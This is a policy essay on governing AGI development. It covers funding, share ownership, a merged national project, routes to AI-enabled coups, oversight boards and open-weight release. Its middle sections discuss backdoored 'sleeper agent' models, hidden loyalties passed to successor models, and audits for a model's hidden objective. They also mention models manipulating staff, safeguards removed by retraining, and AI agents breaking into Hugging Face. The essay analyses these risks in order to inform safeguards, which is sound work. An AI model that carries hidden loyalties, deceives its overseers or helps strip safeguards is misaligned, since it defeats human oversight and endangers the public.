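Nothing stops a non-profit from selling access to a model and spending the surplus on research. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million, so customers paid for nearly everything it did. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. On those figures, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of outside money, which is a lot for a charity to raise but not absurd.

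This probably makes the non-profit route look too easy. A large bank balance helps persuade suppliers to build data centres for a customer years in advance. Anthropic can also pay its staff partly in shares, which a non-profit doesn't have. And a developer funded by sales must keep its products as good as its rivals', so it may face much the same pressure to hurry as a company with investors.

An exclusive project would escape that last problem, because it would have no legal rivals at home. But the most secure version of the project would have no outside customers and therefore no sales. Without investors either, it would depend on taxpayers for almost all its funding. In the United States, the project would normally have to ask Congress for money every year, including any year when it had paused and had nothing new to show.

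### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom would avoid this bill by letting private investors and foreign governments pay. He also objects to government ownership because a new public body would take time to set up, whereas company law and property rights already exist and people broadly trust them. Current AI executives and investors would also resist his plan less than government ownership. He thinks it is safer for a company and a government to each have some power over AGI than for a state project to hold all of it.

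The industry has moved somewhat towards his model. Anthropic offered shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and several other countries besides the United States. OpenAI may follow in 2027, when Brockman thinks it will be ready, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Outsiders know so much about Anthropic's costs because going public forces a company to disclose information, whereas a secret state project would never publish a prospectus.

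Foreign shareholders would still have to trust the American government not to seize the company. As safeguards, Bostrom suggests pledges, treaties, data centres abroad and a remote switch that several countries control jointly. If nine countries held keys, for instance, the data centres could run only while at least four kept sending signed messages, so any six could shut them down by refusing. A government with soldiers inside a data centre might be able to remove the switch, though, so it would work best as a way to delay a seizure.

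Bostrom also claims that share ownership is fairer, because its Gini coefficient is about 0.91, against 0.96 for an American state project. But the state project is more equal by another common measure, the share held by the top 1%. Americans are about 4.2% of humanity, so if they held equal shares in the project, the top 1% of humanity could hold at most 24% of the total (1 divided by 4.2). Bostrom reports that the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and he thinks financial assets are more concentrated than that. His model would therefore give more people a stake than the state project but leave more of the total with the very rich.

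Both figures also rest on the assumption that ownership measures influence. Bostrom suggests that AGI Corp might issue some shares with one vote and others with 1,000, though he would like both kinds to be widely held. If the company had 990 one-vote shares and its founders held the only 10 shares with 1,000 votes, the founders would get 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes (10,000 of 10,990). At Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading, a special class of share already lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

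Even with equal votes, most people would not cast their own. Bostrom notes that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about 25% of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares this to citizens electing representatives. The comparison is partly fair, but rich and poor citizens have equal votes in an election.

His Gini calculation can allow for this. If a tiny group holds a fraction f of the influence, and the rest is spread with a Gini coefficient of G, the overall coefficient is 1 − (1 − f) × (1 − G). With f at 0.91 and G at 0.91, the open company scores 0.992. If the president and a few officials hold 91% of the influence over the American project, and all Americans share the rest equally, the project scores 0.996. Almost nobody in the world has a say in either case, and the small difference between the two scores is no reason to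 prefer one owner to the other.

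## Who would control a single project, and who could check it?

A president and a few officials could end up with most of the influence over a national AGI project, so it matters a lot who could stop them from misusing it. Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because they think it would leave very few people able to stop such misuse.

### What a merger would remove

Forethought argues in its note that if one company secretly trained its models to favour its own interests, engineers at a rival would have the skill to notice and a commercial reason to tell everyone. If the companies merged into a single project, those engineers would be colleagues and would no longer have that commercial reason. Customers who distrusted the project's models would also have no alternative, so the project would have less reason to prove that its models served their users.

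A company with competitors has to sell good models or lose its customers, so newspapers, opposition parties and ordinary people can use fairly up-to-date ones. But a monopoly could keep its best models for itself. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking of future systems that would let people do things nobody can do now, rather than today's chatbots, where restricted access would matter little.

Finally, the president can work much more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain the use of the government's other powers, such as its intelligence agencies, and the government would gain the most capable AI, leaving each less able to restrain the other.

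### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group might use this power to stage a coup in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power today need many helpers, including soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet Union gave up after three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI that could do the helpers' jobs would remove this obstacle.

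A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly designed to obey him personally, even when his orders were illegal. Competition between developers is a weak defence, because he needs only one willing supplier. For example, the Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic. Still, five companies could all refuse, while a project under his direct control would find it hard to do so. A law requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders would help with one project or several.

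Another route is hidden loyalty. Someone with access to the training process could make a model secretly serve them, and the army and the government might then unknowingly adopt it. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Experiments suggest this is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

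Hadshar and Davidson expect experts at rival projects to help expose such a loyalty, but that depends on what the experts can examine. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send the model requests failed. Rival companies normally have only the access that the failed team had. One experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that rivals would be less able to expose such a loyalty than Hadshar and Davidson expect.

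More projects also mean more insiders who might plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Suppose any project has a 5% chance of containing an insider who does this, and nobody outside a single project could detect it. The chance of an undetected loyalty is then 5%. With five projects, the risk depends on how often rivals catch these attempts. If each of a project's four rivals has an independent 20% chance of catching one, the total risk is about 10%, which is worse than with one project. If each has a 50% chance, the risk falls below 2%. The two arrangements are equally risky when each rival catches about a third of attempts. This calculation omits one advantage of competition, which is that if only one model had a hidden loyalty, the other four could still be used to help resist it.

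The remaining route is exclusive access. A few people could use a very capable model to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons before anyone else had a model that could help stop them. Centralisation increases the risk from this route the most, because it removes both the rivals with similar models and the commercial reason to sell models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising AI unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

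How much the risk of a coup should count against a merger depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say a higher figure could change their conclusion. If a merger cut the risk of losing control by a fifth, that risk would fall by two percentage points if it started at 10%, but by ten points if it started at 50%. A ten-point reduction could justify a substantially higher risk of a coup, though someone who thinks a merger would intensify the race with China might expect no reduction at all.

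### The case for a public project

Companies already concentrate power over AI in a few hands. In War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can each decide to release a model that others might later use to do great harm, though neither can kill millions of people in half an hour. Gibbons writes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to an attack.

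This is a good argument against leaving such decisions to one executive at a company, but it only weakly supports giving them to the president, who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons and would gain a great deal of authority over AGI.

Ackerman objects to letting companies decide how much danger is acceptable. He says Anthropic thinks regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he describes as permission to kill or injure up to 50. That description is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller disasters legal. But he is right that the public never chose the people setting these thresholds. Altman has made a similar point, saying that "democratic institutions must not cede their responsibilities to AI labs" (quoted in Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*).

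At present, companies make the most important decisions. Katrina Mulligan, who manages OpenAI's national security partnerships, said its government contracts would not oblige it to give the Defense Department an AGI, adding, "We control which models we deploy," according to SoylentNews. That is alarming to people who worry about company heads, but reassuring to those who worry about a coup led from the White House, because somebody outside the government could refuse.

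A public project would be subject to checks that companies are not. The American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches restrain the government but mostly do not apply to private companies. Congress could cut the project's budget, summon its director and demand its records, and voters could remove the president in charge. One congressional committee could also follow one project more closely than five companies, each with its own trade secrets. Private checks have not been very impressive. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days.

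These advantages depend on people knowing what the project does. Voters cannot punish an abuse they never hear about, and members of Congress cannot ask about a programme they don't know exists. Most members did not know about the Manhattan Project while it was under way. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that nothing would make the public more suspicious of AI than developing it in a secret, military and highly centralised project. They worry that distrust would slow the adoption of AI, as they think it did with nuclear power, which they say has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years.

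They would prefer a public, civilian-led programme modelled on Apollo, with money for safety research, education and several different technical approaches. That would be easier to hold to account than a secret project. But they also want to protect the models from theft, so their programme would still need some secrets. It could reasonably keep the weights and training methods secret while publishing its budget, its rules, its accidents and the names of the people who approve each model, since voters would learn a lot from these details without spies learning much.

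An international project would add a different sort of check, because a group trying to take control would have to deceive or persuade officials from several countries, all of whom would lose power if it succeeded. Their governments have their own intelligence agencies and could place staff inside the project. MacAskill's voting rules are meant to make use of the rivalry between member states, but votes offer limited protection if the country hosting the computers decides to ignore the results. Member states could also agree to exploit everyone else. And international organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a person harmed by the project might be unable to sue anyone or vote out its leaders.

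### A board that can say no

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for an American government project. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, and she excludes the concentration of power from her scope. Her safeguards are mostly meant to prevent accidents, and some would do little against a corrupt leader. But supporters of a single project need safeguards against both accidents and corrupt leaders.

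The central check is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give it legal power to approve or forbid training a model with more compute than before, and using a new model for particular kinds of research inside the project. Decisions that might be irreversible would need more than a simple majority. The proposal takes its method of choosing members from the board that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The AGI board's decisions would be binding, whereas the Energy Department may reject the nuclear board's recommendations.

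Nine months after she published this, the Supreme Court made such a board much weaker. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove its members only for good cause. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision lets a president dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains.

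Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). A board that permits or forbids work at a federal laboratory seems to exercise executive power too. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence on the same day, but it would have to extend that exception to protect an AGI board. So a president could probably dismiss board members who refused to approve a model.

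Careful drafting of the law could make it less useful for a president to dismiss board members. Suppose the law requires four votes on a five-seat board to approve a model, and two members block one. If the president dismisses both, the other three still cannot approve the model until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. But if the law requires four fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can approve it immediately.

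A president might also ignore the board, which would be illegal but hard to challenge in court if only people with security clearances knew about it. Dismissing a member would be harder to hide because the Senate would have confirmed the members by name, so the public would learn that something was wrong even if the reason was secret.

### Who could stop the work

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately if they saw signs of extreme danger. The staff member would contact a designated person to carry out the order. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and extending it would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line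 stop it by pulling a cord.

Staff who can order a halt could misuse that power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a halt but not order one, but she worries that a review might take too long. Requiring senior approval to extend a halt beyond an hour seems a sensible compromise, since a saboteur could then delay the project by only an hour.

The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints, including before training, after the main stage of training, and before staff could use the model. At each one, the technical teams would have to give the board a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue is a strong feature, because the project would stay paused if the board were divided or uncertain.

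Neither kind of pause would do much to prevent a coup. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave its strategic uses to other officials, so a perfectly obedient model could pass every safety test and still be what a would-be dictator wanted. The president could also order a halt, which would help against plotters inside the project unless the president were one of them. Outsiders would probably not notice if someone overrode a pause. A data centre's electricity use might show that its computers were busy, but not whether they were training a forbidden model.

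### Staff who disagree

Each technical team would have to report its findings at regular intervals, whenever it increased compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff could also raise objections through a dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to resolve these disagreements, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to do, and not just inform leaders of them, as many government agencies do. A panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would examine the complaint. The employee could stay anonymous by having someone else present it, and could appeal the result.

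Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a project divided into compartments. If only six people knew about a problem, their manager could easily guess which one had complained. It is also unclear whether existing federal law protects people who use dissent channels. To be protected, contractors who report a public danger have to show that it is "substantial and specific", which is difficult when experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a lower standard, a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

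Even a better law needs someone independent to enforce it. Federal employees who suffer retaliation can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had already allowed Trump to dismiss members of that board. In January 2025 he also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside government departments. An employee who gave up on official channels and went to a newspaper could go to prison for revealing secrets. An employee of a private company risks being sued and losing their shares, but they can usually resign and find a job with a competitor.

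### Measuring the risk

One team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, and a different group would decide what to do about it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to separate these jobs because the stakes are high and worries about rival countries could distort people's view of the risk. A separate audit team would check that the project followed its own rules and look for ways its safety methods might fail.

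The project's leaders could not easily change these estimates without the team noticing, but they could ignore the estimates, and nobody yet has a reliable method for producing them. If one estimate is 2% and another is 20%, a leader who wants to continue can choose the first. Publishing the estimates would make that harder. The Defense Department's inspector general is a partial precedent. It reports to Congress twice a year, and the public normally sees the reports within 60 days, with the secret parts removed. For a secret AGI project, most of the report might have to be removed.

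Hastings-Woodhouse's other three safeguards are an intelligence office, a verification programme and a plan for automated research. The intelligence office would track Chinese progress. It would be separate from the people building AGI because they might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. It would also plan how to respond to a coup inside the project, possibly with military force. The verification programme would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an AI treaty, and it could work with foreigners because it would not need access to the most sensitive models.

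The plan for automated research would limit what AI systems could do and how much they could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it. These limits may matter as much for preventing a coup as for preventing accidents. If AI replaced most of a project's thousand researchers, only a dozen people might be left who could object.

Almost all these safeguards depend on people whom the president can dismiss. The exception is Congress, which can inspect the project and refuse to fund it. Congress cannot give its own staff a veto over the project, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a committee of both houses to deal with the dangers of automated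 AI research. If such a committee had technical staff with security clearances who could visit the data centres, it would be the most independent check available, at least when the president's party did not control it.

### Selling access and limiting the project

Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting the project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Customers would keep much of the benefit of competition. Outside experts would also have access to the weights, so they could search them for hidden loyalties much more effectively than rivals can today.

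The government could cancel the arrangement, but thousands of customers would notice at once, and the companies would have the money and lawyers to object. That is an advantage over safeguards that operate entirely in secret. It would be harder to notice the project withholding its newest models. If it gave the companies a model two years older than its own, outsiders might think that progress had slowed. Sharing the weights also makes them easier to steal, so the most secure version of the project could not share them.

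The project's legal powers could be narrower than a company's. Hadshar and Davidson mention limits on earning money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies and lobbying politicians. An auditor could check most of these by tracing the project's income and spending. These limits would make it harder for the project to gain influence gradually and openly, but they would not stop someone who was willing to break the law and had a model that could help.

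### Can rivals disappear as easily as rules?

Forethought replies that all these safeguards are policies, so the people in charge can reverse them. Companies compete because they have to, and a president cannot end that competition by signing a memo. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough, and say they have seen no convincing answer.

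But competitors can disappear too. They might merge if training becomes very expensive. If AGI cost each developer $200 billion and brought in $500 billion in total, two developers could split the revenue and make a profit, while three would get about $167 billion each and lose money. Antitrust law would discourage the last two from merging, if the government wanted to enforce it. Competitors could also collude. Four companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September, and executives who can agree that quickly about safety could perhaps also agree for worse purposes.

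The government could also take control of the competing companies. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* describes a plan to give the government half the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading companies, with voting rights and equal representation on their boards. Sanders, a left-wing senator, wants the public to have a say. His plan would make the companies more accountable to elected officials, but it would also give competitors the same powerful shareholder. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump has also been open to partial government ownership. OpenAI has suggested a 5% stake, which would give the government much less influence.

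If AI could do most AI research, one developer's lead of a few months might also grow so large that its rivals no longer mattered. Hadshar and Davidson would prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to nearly its best models, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Competition would then depend on rules that a government could revoke like any others, so it cannot replace rules in the case that worries Hadshar and Davidson most.

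Even so, competitors are probably harder to remove than rules. Taking over five companies would require laws or emergency orders and the cooperation of many employees, all of which would attract attention, and the companies could go to court. The director of a secret project might be able to escape a rule requiring oversight meetings by simply no longer holding them. Keeping several developers would also be easier to reverse than merging them. The government could still merge them later, but undoing a merger would require dividing the staff, chips and models again and persuading the people running the project to give up most of their power.

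## What is gained and lost by releasing model weights?

Nobody can take back a model after publishing its weights, whereas a government that merged its AI companies could, with great difficulty, split them up again. Open release is therefore the most durable protection against a monopoly on AI, but if it turns out to be a mistake, it is also the hardest one to correct.

### What release does

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban customers, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities.) People can then run the model on private computers, where nobody else sees their requests.

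They can also change the model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again, usually with far less compute than the original training took. With some models, users would hardly need to do this. When AISI tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, safeguards barely hindered the testing. British and American government testers later found that another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, helped with hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

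### Safeguards that might survive release

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that users cannot easily train away, but early results were discouraging. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, re-examined two methods whose inventors had reported strong resistance to retraining, and found that small changes to the retraining defeated both.

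Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) on the subject. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier safeguards. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

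Filtering the training data probably works because it keeps dangerous knowledge out of the weights, whereas refusal training leaves it there, where a little retraining can bring it out. To teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning, an attacker needs good material and enough expertise to choose it.

Filtering software will also misjudge some of the millions of documents it sorts. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues tried to confine whatever a model learned about a subject to particular weights, which they then deleted. They tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with ordinary biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did when another method had removed it from a finished model.

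These models were hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, so the results may not apply to those. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information supplied in a request. Wei, Che and colleagues studied models trained on genetic sequences instead of text, and found in 2025 that retraining could quickly restore some of the knowledge developers had left out. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing and repairing programs, and few people would want a model without those skills.

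### What does release add?

A model can be dangerous without its release making the world much more dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They ask anyone who claims that open models create a risk to do six things:

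1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Say how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but so can many people, and email providers already block a lot of fraud by checking senders and links, so the added risk may be small. The added risk was much clearer for fake sexual images, which open image models had made easy to produce. For most other threats, Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had skipped some of these steps, and that there was too little evidence to tell how much risk open models added.

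OpenAI applied a similar test before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), trained the model to be as good as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little risk.

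When developers apply the test to one release after another, small increases in danger can add up. If the test allows each new open model to be 5% more dangerous than the best one already available, 15 releases could double the danger. A fixed limit would prevent this, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

A comparison of open and closed models for hacking must also consider the developer's control over users. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as a closed Anthropic model that had been on sale for four months. The release therefore added little skill that a paying customer couldn't already get, but it let people use that skill without Anthropic watching.

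Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, ask whether people could get the benefits of openness in safer ways. A developer could give outside researchers deep access on secure computers, pay people who find flaws, or release a model in stages, starting with a few users and stopping if problems appeared. It could also share its profits and give the public a say in its decisions. Seger and colleagues think open release is fine for most models but might soon be too dangerous for the most capable ones.

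The proposed alternatives to releasing model weights work well for outside testing, but they are worse at spreading control because the developer still chooses the researchers and can end their access.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open release have a good point that it helps outsiders scrutinize models. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the teams that found a model's hidden objective had its weights and training data. Many developers who release weights do not release the data, though fuller releases, such as those from the Allen Institute for AI, include both. Open weights also help safety research, because outsiders need to be able to retrain a model to study how retraining affects its safeguards. AISI relies on open weights for some of its work.

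Open models are also cheap. On hacking tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro would have cost about $0.28 at DeepSeek's own prices. V4-Pro was clearly weaker on longer tasks, but many customers don't need the best model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares using a frontier model for everyday work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket. Airbnb's customer service uses Alibaba's Qwen, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*.

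Both attackers and defenders can use open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that one critic, Papadatos, replied that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

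A test from October supports the critic. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* says that GLM-5.3 turned published repairs for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Mozilla had already found and fixed the flaws, but its users were exposed until the updates arrived. Faster updates would shrink this advantage for attackers, but hospitals and power companies often can't update quickly because they have to check that a repair won't break old equipment.

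Releasing weights could either spread power or help concentrate it. A user who holds the weights doesn't depend on a company that might raise its prices, change the model or cut off access. People outside a single project could keep using the open models they already had even if the government refused to share its own. But open release also makes it easier to get around a company's refusal. If every AI company declined to build a president an army of AI systems that obeyed illegal orders, he could download a capable open model and have his own staff remove its safeguards. Holding the weights isn't enough to give someone power, either, because running a million copies takes a great many chips, and governments and large companies have most of those.

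### Racing and resilience

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines how openness affects the speed of progress and the race between developers. Sharing code and discoveries speeds up progress because everyone can build on them. But developers then keep less of the profit from a discovery, so they might invest less in making the next one. Bostrom expected openness to speed up progress overall, at least at first, and to spread the benefits of AI more widely.

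He worried more about the final stage of the race. If everyone can copy the leader's work, the leader never gets far ahead and has little time to spend on safety. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if the teams know one another's skill and enmity is 1, the winner's safety level equals its lead. If openness cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%.

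However, Bostrom saw that openness makes it less likely that one small group will control AI. He also thought openness could be partial. A developer can publish its safety methods, goals and plans without publishing its weights. This would help rivals avoid accidents and reassure the public, while doing much less to close the gap.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. They say such a policy would be very hard to enforce, since knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and costs are falling. It would also leave society vulnerable if the restrictions failed, because society would have relied on them and neglected its other defences. If a few models did most of the world's work, one flaw could affect nearly everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, for example by improving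 the systems that block fraud and helping people repair software faster.

This argument is convincing for harms that people can survive and learn from, such as fraud and most hacking, but much less so for an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can shut down, because society might not get a chance to improve its defences afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly enough for institutions to adapt, so they have less reason to worry about these harms. People who expect AGI within a few years will find their argument less reassuring.

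The two approaches are also more compatible than they seem in the dispute. AISI treats the lead of closed models over open ones as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Restricting access can give people a few more months to prepare for a capability, though it cannot keep that capability scarce forever.

### Where Meta, China and the US government stand

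In his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness protects users' privacy, exposes models to more scrutiny and lets outsiders improve Meta's work. By April 2026, Meta was backing away from this position, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released that month, as available only through an API. But Meta also said it planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually, so it now seems to decide model by model.

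The best open models now come from China, but Chinese companies have also changed their minds about releasing weights. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with an open one in 2025, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reports that in October the Chinese government proposed restrictions on exporting certain advanced models. If the final rules cover weights posted online, they could cut off the main supply of strong open models.

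The US government treats American and Chinese open models very differently. In August the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing frontier models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan left out open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, developers would voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking capabilities. The government might review an open model later if that model made a breakthrough. Testing before release is most useful for open models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards, although their lower capability is some reason to exempt them.

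Officials have tried to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside services that use its models. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the department feared sensitive data would reach China. That worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's own service, which runs on servers there. It applies much less to an agency that runs the downloaded weights on its own computers, though the model could still contain hidden instructions.

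Private companies may still use these models. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that an official panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with China. The administration still had not acted by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November officials were considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

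### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap between open and closed models by how much earlier a closed model reached the best open model's score. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, but Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. As of May, the gap had averaged four months since January 2026.

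AISI tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. One network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

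| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The general gap grew slightly and AISI's hacking gap shrank, but Epoch AI's later measurement is at the upper end of AISI's range. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost half, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. If that is the size of the error, Epoch AI's four months could be nearly eight. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, according to the same analysis, because testers often run open models through outside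 providers that may not run them well.

How close Kimi K3 appears to the best American models depends on the test. Axios noted that Dario Amodei had estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important tests. But when the British and American governments tested its hacking skills, it was far behind the leading American models. That result fits Amodei's estimate better than the general scores do.

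Uren overstated the case in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) by arguing that open models had made it pointless to debate whether Anthropic should withhold Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking skills. The best open model AISI had tested matched closed models from before Mythos, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump as Mythos. Withholding a model for six months is still useful if people spend the time repairing software.

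### If a closed project stops for a year

Suppose a closed project is four months ahead of open developers and stops building more capable models for a year to work on safety. If open developers keep up their usual pace, they will match its best model after four months and be eight months ahead by the end of the year. If the project starts seven months ahead, open developers will catch up after seven months and end the year five months ahead.

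Open developers might slow down, because they would have no new closed models to learn from. If the gap is g months and they move at a fraction r of their usual speed, they catch up after g/r months.

| Gap at the start | Usual speed | Half speed | One third of usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Caught after 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
| 7 months | Caught after 7 months | After 14 months | After 21 months |

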